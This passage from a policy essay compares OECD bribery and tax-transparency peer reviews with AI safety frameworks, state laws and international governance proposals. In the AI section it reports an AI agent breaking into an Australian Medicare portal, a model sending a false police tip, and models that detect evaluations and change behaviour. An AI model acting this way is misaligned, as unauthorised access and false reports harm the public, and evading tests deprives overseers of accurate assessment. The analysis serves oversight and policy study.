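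To do that, reviewers need to notice a decline early, but their main statistics come from the governments under review. A government that has lost interest in foreign bribery can open fewer investigations, and convictions may not fall for years. Bonucci and Daniel suggest checking official figures against press reports, civil society monitoring and what lawyers see in practice.

Reports of specific allegations would be particularly useful. Reviewers can't know how many bribes a country's companies pay, but they can list the public allegations and ask what prosecutors did about each one. The list would miss unreported bribes, and it would be longer for countries with an active press. Even so, if a country had followed up only two of 40 allegations, reviewers could ask it to explain the other 38, which they couldn't do if they knew only that it had opened two investigations.

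People who report that a government isn't enforcing its own law may face retaliation. Bonucci and Daniel propose that these people send their information to organisations such as Transparency International or the International Bar Association, which would combine it and forward it to the OECD before each meeting. This would offer some protection, but not much if only three people could have known about a dropped case. Combining reports also removes details that reviewers might need to check them. Many of the lawyers who would supply information defend companies accused of bribery, so reviewers would have to keep those clients' interests in mind.

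Bonucci and Daniel also want each country to state its enforcement goals for the next cycle, so reviewers can check whether it met them. They concede that promises are easy to make and hard to test. A country could also promise something easy, such as a training course for prosecutors, and get credit for delivering it.

Participants were wary of comparing countries directly, because governments dislike league tables and can game them, but they asked the OECD to break its enforcement data down by year, which would take little effort. The OECD's headline figures are totals since 1999, so a country that stopped prosecuting a decade ago keeps its old total. Even these totals aren't entirely reliable. The cumulative number of civil and administrative sanctions for foreign bribery fell from 209 at the end of 2021 to 201 at the end of 2024, presumably because the counting method changed.

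## Bank secrecy and tax: from information on request to automatic exchange

The OECD's bribery group is still deciding what its next reviews should examine, but governments have already replaced the main rule behind the OECD's tax reviews. In 2009 they announced the end of bank secrecy, relying on a rule that tax havens could satisfy without losing many customers. In 2014 they adopted a new rule that requires banks to report foreign customers' accounts every year, whether or not anyone asks.

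When a French household saves with a French bank, the bank tells the tax office what the savings earn, but the tax office used to rely on the household to declare earnings from a Swiss bank. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an estimate that households worldwide kept about 8% of their financial wealth in tax havens.

### Twelve agreements

The OECD began urging tax havens to share information in the late 1990s, with little success. *Pathologies in International Policy Transfer* (Eccleston and Woodward, 2014) reports that only 11 agreements based on the OECD's model had been signed by 2006. Then the financial crisis left rich countries short of revenue. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions, and the OECD listed 42 havens that fell short of its standard. To get off the list, a haven had to sign 12 agreements to supply tax information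 on request. Within five days, all of them had promised to do so, and they signed more than 300 agreements by the end of the year.

Havens gave up little by meeting the rule, partly because it didn't specify who the 12 partners should be. A haven that depended on German and French money could sign with small countries whose residents had never banked there. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and these treaties did nothing for the countries losing tax. Even if all 12 partners had been useful, they would have made up only about one in twenty of the countries and territories a haven could have signed with.

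The agreements were also hard to use. A tax office had to name a taxpayer and show a well-documented suspicion, so it already needed to know much of what it was trying to find out. A senior tax official told Eccleston and Woodward that requests work well against a known suspect, but that tax offices generally don't know who the evaders are. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

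Defenders of the standard replied that even a small chance of getting caught might deter people.

### Where the deposits went

Johannesen and Zucman tested this with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from the main financial centres. The data showed how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. The researchers compared pairs such as France and Switzerland before and after they signed a treaty, using pairs without a treaty as the control group:

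log(deposits) = constant + β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect + error

Here "treaty" is 1 once the pair has an agreement and 0 before. The pair effect controls for lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, and the quarter effect controls for shocks that hit everyone, such as the financial crisis. They estimated β at −0.116, so a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Companies with no reason to hide from the tax office own perhaps half of these deposits, so the fall among evaders may have been closer to 22%.

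The treaties led some people to move their money, but most of it seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that still had no treaty with it, and had no such effect in havens that did. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the standard and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%. A haven that had signed 12 treaties therefore had good reason to stop.

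After France and Switzerland agreed to share information, a wealth manager advised one of France's richest people to move $160 million from Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. The case became public because someone taped their conversations, and the money went back to France only after newspapers reported the recordings.

Treaties had no effect on deposits between banks, which people don't use to evade personal tax, so a general decline in the more cooperative havens probably doesn't explain the study's main result. But the data cover only deposits, and foreigners keep about three-quarters of their Swiss funds in shares and bonds. Some customers may also have left their money where it was and started paying tax on it. Johannesen and Zucman found no sign of this in Switzerland but couldn't rule it out elsewhere.

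Eccleston and Woodward think "mock compliance" arguably describes how many havens responded to the OECD's earlier proposals, but not what happened after 2009. Most havens then passed the laws the standard required, including Switzerland, despite strong opposition from its financial industry. But the standard required too little, so this is mostly a case of means–ends decoupling. A treaty between two havens is harder to defend, since it had no obvious purpose besides helping them reach 12 treaties.

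They partly blame the OECD itself. An international organisation gets credit and funding for brokering an agreement, so it has an incentive to propose something that everyone can sign. Automatic exchange would have met fierce resistance, including from OECD members. The United States had earlier threatened to stop funding the OECD over its tax campaign.

### Better reviews of the old rule

The G20 also backed a stronger Global Forum, the OECD-hosted body that reviews tax transparency and now has over 170 members. The Forum dropped the requirement of 12 agreements and told members to make agreements with all relevant partners. Its reviews had two phases, one to examine a country's laws and one to check whether the country answered information requests in practice.

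A multilateral tax convention then made the choice of partners much less important, because each member can request information from all the others. The convention had 99 members by October 2017, according to the Tax Justice Network's *Key Financial Secrecy Indicator 19*.

A review of laws could still give false reassurance. Panama passed the first phase of its review and, by December 2015, was no longer on the OECD's list of laggards. In April 2016, little more than a week after the Panama Papers leak, the OECD's summary again singled out Panama and one other jurisdiction. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, noticed the change by comparing archived versions.

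The Global Forum's second round of reviews, which began in 2016, rates law and practice together. According to the tax news site Regfollower, 88% of the 129 jurisdictions graded are compliant or largely compliant, 9% are partially compliant and 2% are non-compliant.

These grades rest on better evidence than many peer reviews do, because a tax office that asked for a bank statement knows whether it arrived. For the June 2026 monitoring report, 53 members supplied more than 800 comments on their partners (OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026)), and 70% of the comments were positive, according to the OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency*. But members can't comment on requests they never made, and a haven can answer every request promptly while still holding thousands of accounts that no foreign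 tax office knows about.

Old problems also persist. In the 14 newest monitoring reports, countries had at least provisionally dealt with 36% of the recommendations (OECD's *Outcomes and aggregate results*). Ten jurisdictions are under closer follow-up because they have made no material progress on some recommendations for more than three years.

### How automatic exchange works

The push for a different rule came largely from the United States. In 2010, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report their American customers to the US tax authority. A bank that refuses faces a 30% tax on its income from the United States, which few international banks could afford. Five large European countries agreed with the United States on a way for banks to report through their own governments, and soon wanted similar data for themselves. The G20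 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013. The OECD approved its Common Reporting Standard on 15 July 2014, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), and the first exchanges took place in 2017.

Suppose a French dentist keeps €400,000 in a bank in Singapore:

1. When she opens the account, she signs a "self-certification" stating where she is resident for tax and giving her French tax number. The bank has to check that this is plausible given what else it knows about her. If she uses a company that merely holds investments, the bank must identify the people who control it.
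2. After the end of the year, the bank sends Singapore's tax authority her name, address, date of birth, tax number and account number, together with the balance and the income paid into the account.
3. Singapore checks the file for errors and sends her details to France by 30 September.
4. The French tax office matches the record to her tax return. If she left out the interest, it can write to her or open an audit. If the record looks faulty, it can ask Singapore to correct it.

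France no longer has to suspect the dentist before it can receive information about the account. Singapore's compliance also now produces information that another government can check, whereas under the old rule a haven could comply by signing an agreement and waiting for requests.

But France can check only what it receives. It will notice if an account record lacks a tax number, but if a bank leaves out the whole account, France can't tell the holder from a taxpayer with no money abroad. IAEA inspectors had the same difficulty with Iraq's declarations. So somebody in Singapore has to check that the banks report every account they should.

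### What the reviews of automatic exchange found

The Global Forum grades countries separately on their laws for automatic exchange and on how well they apply them. The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) ("AEOI" means automatic exchange of information) gives these results:

| | Top grade | Middle grade | Bottom grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws (118 jurisdictions) | 73 (62%) | 41 (35%) | 4 (3%) |
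| Practice (108 jurisdictions) | 68 (63%) | 19 (18%) | 21 (19%) |

The OECD reports that 97% of jurisdictions have their legal frameworks fully or substantially in place, a figure that combines the top two grades for laws. Comparing the grades for laws with those for practice has the same flaw as FATF's 2022 study, because the grades for laws include improvements up to 2025, while most of the grades for practice date from 2022.

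Of the 21 jurisdictions that failed on practice, ten, including the Bahamas, Belize and the Seychelles, had the top grade for their laws. All 21 failed on making their banks collect and report the right information, but only six also failed on sending it abroad. Most of them were sending files on time or nearly so, without a proper system for checking whether the files were right.

The Global Forum's second round of practice reviews concentrates on this. It covers the 99 jurisdictions that committed to start exchanging in 2017 or 2018, and assessors visit each one to meet officials and financial firms. They had made 91 visits by the time of the 2025 report, and the OECD scheduled the grades for publication in 2026. The interim findings suggest that governments have become much more active:

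- Since 2022 they have carried out more than 2,400 in-depth reviews covering over 20,000 financial institutions, and found about 700 institutions that substantially failed to comply.
- They identified around 1.9 million accounts that institutions had misreported or left out in 2022, and 1.8 million in 2023.
- They have imposed over 4,400 penalties, after an early period in which many preferred to let banks correct their mistakes.
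- The number of accounts reported rose from 139 million in 2021 to more than 165 million in the latest data.

The 1.9 million accounts are only a little over 1% of the total, but governments found them by checking a fraction of the institutions, so the real number is probably higher. Some of the other improvements are less impressive than they look. For example, the number of accounts that banks reported as "undocumented" fell from about 1.03 million to 311,000, but the OECD says the earlier figure was high mainly because banks had misunderstood the term.

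### Has hidden wealth fallen?

None of these grades measures tax evasion. Governments do count the extra revenue they identify, and much of it came from taxpayers who disclosed voluntarily before the data arrived. By November 2015, nearly two years before the first exchange, about 30 countries had identified more than €48 billion through voluntary disclosure and similar programmes (OECD (2015)). The total since 2009 is at least €135 billion, over a third of it in developing countries, according to VATupdate's *Strengthening capacities to advance tax transparency and mobilise domestic resources* (2026). Governments report these figures themselves, and they might have collected some of the money anyway.

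Studies of bank deposits provide more independent evidence. O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019), in the OECD working paper *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres*, linked the start of automatic exchange to an average fall of 22% in foreigners' deposits in those centres. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found a fall of a little over a tenth. The second estimate is close to the 11% Johannesen and Zucman found for the old treaties, but automatic exchange covers far more countries at once, which leaves depositors fewer havens to move their money to.

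The amount of money people hold offshore doesn't show whether they pay tax on it. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (2023) estimates that households still hold offshore wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP, much the same as a decade earlier, but that the share escaping tax has dropped from over 90% to roughly a quarter. The estimate of a quarter is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how well banks and tax offices use the system. Even if the true share is half, this would be a much bigger change than anyone has shown for money laundering or foreign bribery.

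Evaders can still avoid the standard. It covers financial accounts but not real estate, and Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) estimate in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* that around a quarter of the money that left havens because of the new rule went into real estate. The dentist could also buy residence or citizenship in a country that sells it and give the bank that country as her tax home. Her bank would then send her details to a government with no interest in them. Langenmayr and Zyska (2023) found in *Escaping the exchange of information* that after countries began selling citizenship, haven deposits attributed to those countries increased.

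The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New OECD report on automatic information exchange* carried an early warning that the standard would exclude poor countries, because a country normally has to send data in order to receive it. Rwanda, for example, has to build a system for reporting foreigners' accounts even though few foreigners hide money there. The warning was too pessimistic. According to Regfollower, 41 developing countries now exchange data, including Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda, which started in 2025. But developing countries make up 56% of the Global Forum's membership, and more than half of them are still outside the exchange. Those that receive data also need staff and reliable taxpayer records to match it with.

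### Peer review or American power?

Threats seem to have brought about most of the big political steps. A decade of persuasion before 2009 produced very few agreements, but when sanctions were threatened, every listed haven made promises in less than a week. FATCA then made automatic reporting practical and hard for banks to refuse. Ludger Schuknecht, writing from the OECD, found that jurisdictions with a large share of the world's offshore wealth made slower progress on both standards, which suggests that peer pressure alone could not overcome their financial interests. He also found that concern for reputation sped up participation, and that the influence of those interests may have weakened over time.

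Peer review probably did more to make the rules work once governments had accepted them. Under automatic exchange, 88 jurisdictions have changed their laws in response to reviews, and countries have addressed 735 of 966 recommendations. The second-round visits gave tax authorities a reason to inspect banks they had left alone. FATCA by itself would mainly have sent data to the United States, but the OECD's common standard let about a hundred other governments exchange data with each other.

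OECD officials have argued that the weak rule of 2009 was a deliberate first step, since countries used to answering requests would find automatic exchange easier to accept. Eccleston and Woodward take this argument seriously, although the officials have an obvious interest in making it. The European Union had been running a limited form of automatic exchange since 2005, so a stronger rule was at least technically possible. Critics also made the old standard embarrassing to defend by showing how little the 12 agreements achieved, and other organisations might have taken over the issue if the OECD didn't act.

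The United States has never joined the system that its law prompted, and it isn't among the 118 jurisdictions in the OECD's review. It sends some information to some countries under its FATCA agreements, but generally not account balances. Cobham (2017) objected in *Empty OECD tax haven blacklist undermines progress* to the OECD's statement that these agreements commit the United States to full reciprocity. Casi and colleagues found signs that the country had become an attractive place for foreigners to hide money.

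In 2016 the OECD drew up new criteria for listing uncooperative tax havens. According to Tax Research UK's *The USA will avoid being cast as a tax haven* (2016), a country could stay off the list by meeting any two of three criteria: a good grade for answering information requests, a commitment to automatic exchange, and a signature on the multilateral convention. The United States had the grade and the signature, so it could stay off the list without committing to automatic exchange.

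## AI safety commitments so far: what was published and what was done

Under the 2009 tax standard, a haven could choose its own 12 treaty partners. AI companies have had even more freedom, because most existing commitments let a company write the rules it promises to follow. The company usually publishes these rules in a safety framework, which describes how it will decide whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is too dangerous to release, and what it will do if so.

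Suppose a company publishes a framework promising to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that fails until it has safeguards. The company follows the framework if it tests every model and holds back those that fail. The framework reduces risk only if the tests identify dangerous models and the safeguards prevent misuse. A company can publish a framework and ignore it, or follow one that doesn't work. Bromley and Powell describe these as two kinds of decoupling.

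### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

| Commitment | What it asks for | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024), voluntary | A published framework with limits on severe risk | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, voluntary | Answers to a questionnaire on managing risk | The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them | No legal penalty |
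| EU code of practice, which companies choose to sign | A framework, reviewed at least yearly, with a log of changes | The EU's AI Office | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publishing and following a framework; reporting critical incidents within 15 days | A state emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
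| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's AI safety act (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit | An independent auditor; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
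| Paris Call (November 2026), voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No common limits to check against | No legal penalty |

Most of the frameworks go back to a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 companies, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the number later rose to 20. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The promise is demanding, but each company decides where its thresholds lie and whether a model has crossed them. It only has to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check that it follows its framework.

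The G7's Hiroshima framework resembles the questionnaire that a country fills in before a FATF evaluation, but no assessors visit afterwards. The Paris Call contains little detail. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that it has no deadlines and that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

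The three American laws go further, because they require large developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. California's law also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a big company can't easily avoid all of them.

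The penalties are small, though. The laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York cut its planned fines of $10 million and $30 million before the law took effect.

Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check each year whether a company has complied. The auditor must explain every deviation from the law, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These requirements should make it much harder for a company to ignore its framework. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the audits confirm compliance with companies' own standards, so a company that promised very little could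 get an excellent report. Downs and colleagues' example of an under-rehearsed orchestra that plays easy music illustrates the same problem. Companies that can be fined for breaking their own frameworks also have a reason to write vague ones.

These arrangements deal with companies. No government examines how well another supervises its own developers, so none of the arrangements is a peer review in the sense that FATF's evaluations are.

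### What the frameworks promise

The 20 Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 that did and six that didn't: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published similar documents, according to METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models. So 14 companies published something, and the six that didn't faced no obvious penalty for breaking a promise to two governments.

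Stelling and colleagues of the French non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs its own decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

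The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Some of the gaps are basic:

- No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet, and none scored above 10% on this.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.
- Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together.

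The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field will fall short of it. But they also calculated that a framework would score 54% if it combined the best provision any company had already adopted on each criterion. That is three times the median, which suggests that most companies could have promised more.

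These scores measure only what companies have published, so a company that ignores its detailed document will score higher than a careful company with a thin one. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. FATF's ratings of a country's laws and of its results can differ in the same way. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether it affected G42's score.

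### Promises that change

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach as long as they publish updates and give reasons. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven companies' frameworks to assess how well the companies do this. It traces 710 commitments through 12 revisions and records whether a reader of the company's own account would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction.

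Eight of the twelve revisions came with the company's own account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and the companies failed to properly identify 64% of them. For 34% of the changes, the company named the general type of commitment but not how it had changed, and it didn't identify another 30% at all. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

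About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to properly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, such as by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The new version removed the figure and the dates and compared progress with "historical rates", but the company described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

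The 75% sounds worse than it is because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakened commitments make up a little under half of all the changes. A company may also have good reason to drop a test that doesn't work. Zhu doesn't infer any intent to hide things, since the people who write these accounts may be more excited about what they added.

The coding needs some caution too. AI models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. They agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether a company had announced it fully or only in part. That uncertainty affects the 64% figure more than the finding that 30% of changes went completely unmentioned.

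Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks. Accounts of the three revisions before that date failed to properly identify 60% of changes, and accounts of the five revisions after it failed to properly identify 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but a company can explain in general terms why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes listing every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would serve the same purpose, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, though not for its largest.

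Like Stelling and colleagues' study, Zhu's measures the quality of what companies published. It doesn't show whether they followed the old or the new commitments.

### Did companies do what they said?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to answer this question, and covers earlier promises that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. It turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

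The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 companies scored zero.

This comes closer to measuring practice than Stelling and colleagues' scores do, but it measures only documented practice. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. A company could therefore score zero either because it left its weights exposed or because it guarded them without saying so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence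 would show that a company had kept them. They also point out that nobody knows how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments.

A few individual cases give better evidence of whether companies follow through. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Stelling and colleagues describe a clearer breach by xAI, which had committed to share its evaluation results. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual model card, a summary of a model's tests and limits. A draft of xAI's framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks,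 and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

Outsiders could spot these failures because they concerned things other people were supposed to receive. The Global Forum's reviewers have a similar advantage when a foreign tax office tells them a bank statement never came. If a company skips an internal test or ignores a bad result, outsiders may have no way to notice.

### The Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip

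Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how reporting works when only the company is likely to notice a problem. In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, largely from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

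| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
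| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discloses the breach at the United Nations | 96 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But it sent the message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and described the problem as a security vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it for another nine days.

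Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese later called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

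The other incident was less serious. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

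Both delays look very long beside the legal deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and California's probably didn't apply to either incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits "critical safety incidents" to four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
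- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

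Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in either case. Even when an agent hacks a government website, the law requires a report only if the agent also deceived its developer or the damage was enormous. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a small model like Haiku may well fall below that. California encourages reports for models under the threshold but doesn't require them.

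Even if the law had applied, it would have shortened only part of the delay. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's records mention the breach, the longest part of the delay.

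The report would also have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lets the state pass reports on to its own agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign agencies, so an Australian agency might still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

Both companies eventually disclosed incidents that they probably had no legal duty to report in California, which supports voluntary reporting. But Services Australia apparently didn't notice the intruder for 12 weeks, and the police website treated the tip as ordinary spam. If neither company had looked, these incidents might never have become known, so the number of disclosed incidents is weak evidence of how many there were.

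OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. A company that doesn't search its records will have fewer incidents to report, just as a country that doesn't investigate foreign bribery will have few cases. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents reported to it. The first summary could be accurate and still omit both the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip.

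### Why the results are so hard to measure

None of these studies or incidents shows whether safety frameworks reduce risk, partly because the harms the frameworks are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose one company's practices leave a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year and another's leave a 1% chance. The first company has a 77% chance of getting through five years without one (0.95⁵), and the second has a 95% chance (0.99⁵). Both will probably have a clean record, even though the first has five times the annual risk. Aviation regulators can learn from many small accidents, but Stelling and colleagues note that some AI harms could be global or irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from them.

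Models also change within months. A country's courts and police will be fairly similar a year after a FATF visit, but an AI company may have replaced its main model by then, or given the old one new tools. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that certifying a system at one point fails if the system changes between measurements. A yearly audit can check whether a company followed its procedures for every model, but it can't show that the latest model is safe.

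Developers hold most of the evidence, too. The same article says that outside testers get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The public may never see some of the models that matter most. The model behind the Medicare breach was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies increasingly use internal models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it keeps the summaries confidential.

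Direct testing avoids some of these problems, as it did with shell companies. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A model trained on descriptions of how people test models may be harder to fool than a firm that sells shell companies.

### The case for starting with transparency

In justifying its law, California's legislature found that developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. It expected standard reports to give the government accurate information and let it respond to emerging risks, without burdening smaller companies. The legislature said safety would depend on developers taking due care as well as on transparency.

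Companies have made a similar case for moving gradually. The Seoul text allows for changes because the science is still developing. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body that would test models up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and become a condition of releasing models in the United States once the process had proved effective. Wang and colleagues criticize how companies have kept their promises, but agree that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches before one becomes law.

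This argument has some merit. Without published frameworks, Stelling and colleagues would have had nothing to score, and nobody could have pointed out that xAI broke its commitment. A regulator that had fixed detailed tests in 2023 would probably have chosen some that are no longer very informative. The rules have also become stricter fairly quickly. Companies made voluntary promises in Seoul in 2024, California turned similar promises into legal duties from 2026, and Illinois will add independent audits in 2028.

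But the later steps aren't guaranteed. New York weakened its penalties before anyone could incur them, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body without government oversight, after a version with federal oversight had stalled (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, but the plan didn't specify how it would enforce them.

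OECD officials defended the weak 2009 tax rule as a first step too, but critics and the threat of a heavy American tax on foreign banks later helped bring about a stronger one. Critics have already assessed AI companies' frameworks carefully, but so far no government has threatened the companies with anything nearly as expensive.

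## Design features for an international AI safety regime

California can fine a company that ignores its own safety framework, but no international body checks how well governments supervise their AI companies. Several proposals would create one. They differ mainly in whom the body would inspect and what would happen to a country that failed.

### What governments and researchers have proposed

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the most detailed plans, called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would certify whole countries, rather than individual companies or models, based on whether they have adopted common safety standards and can enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

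Civil aviation already works much like this. A UN agency audits how governments oversee their airlines. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards.

Under the plan, each country might require licences for:

- Developing and releasing any model that takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ computing operations. The developer would describe the project and its hardware to the national regulator beforehand.
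- Companies that train models with large amounts of computing power, which would have to show that their systems are secure.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. They couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies, and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

A body modelled on the IAEA would send its own inspectors to companies and data centres. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave inspections to national regulators, because governments would worry less about losing industrial secrets and a local regulator can react faster. But a national regulator may also be lenient with a company its government is proud of, so somebody has to check the regulator.

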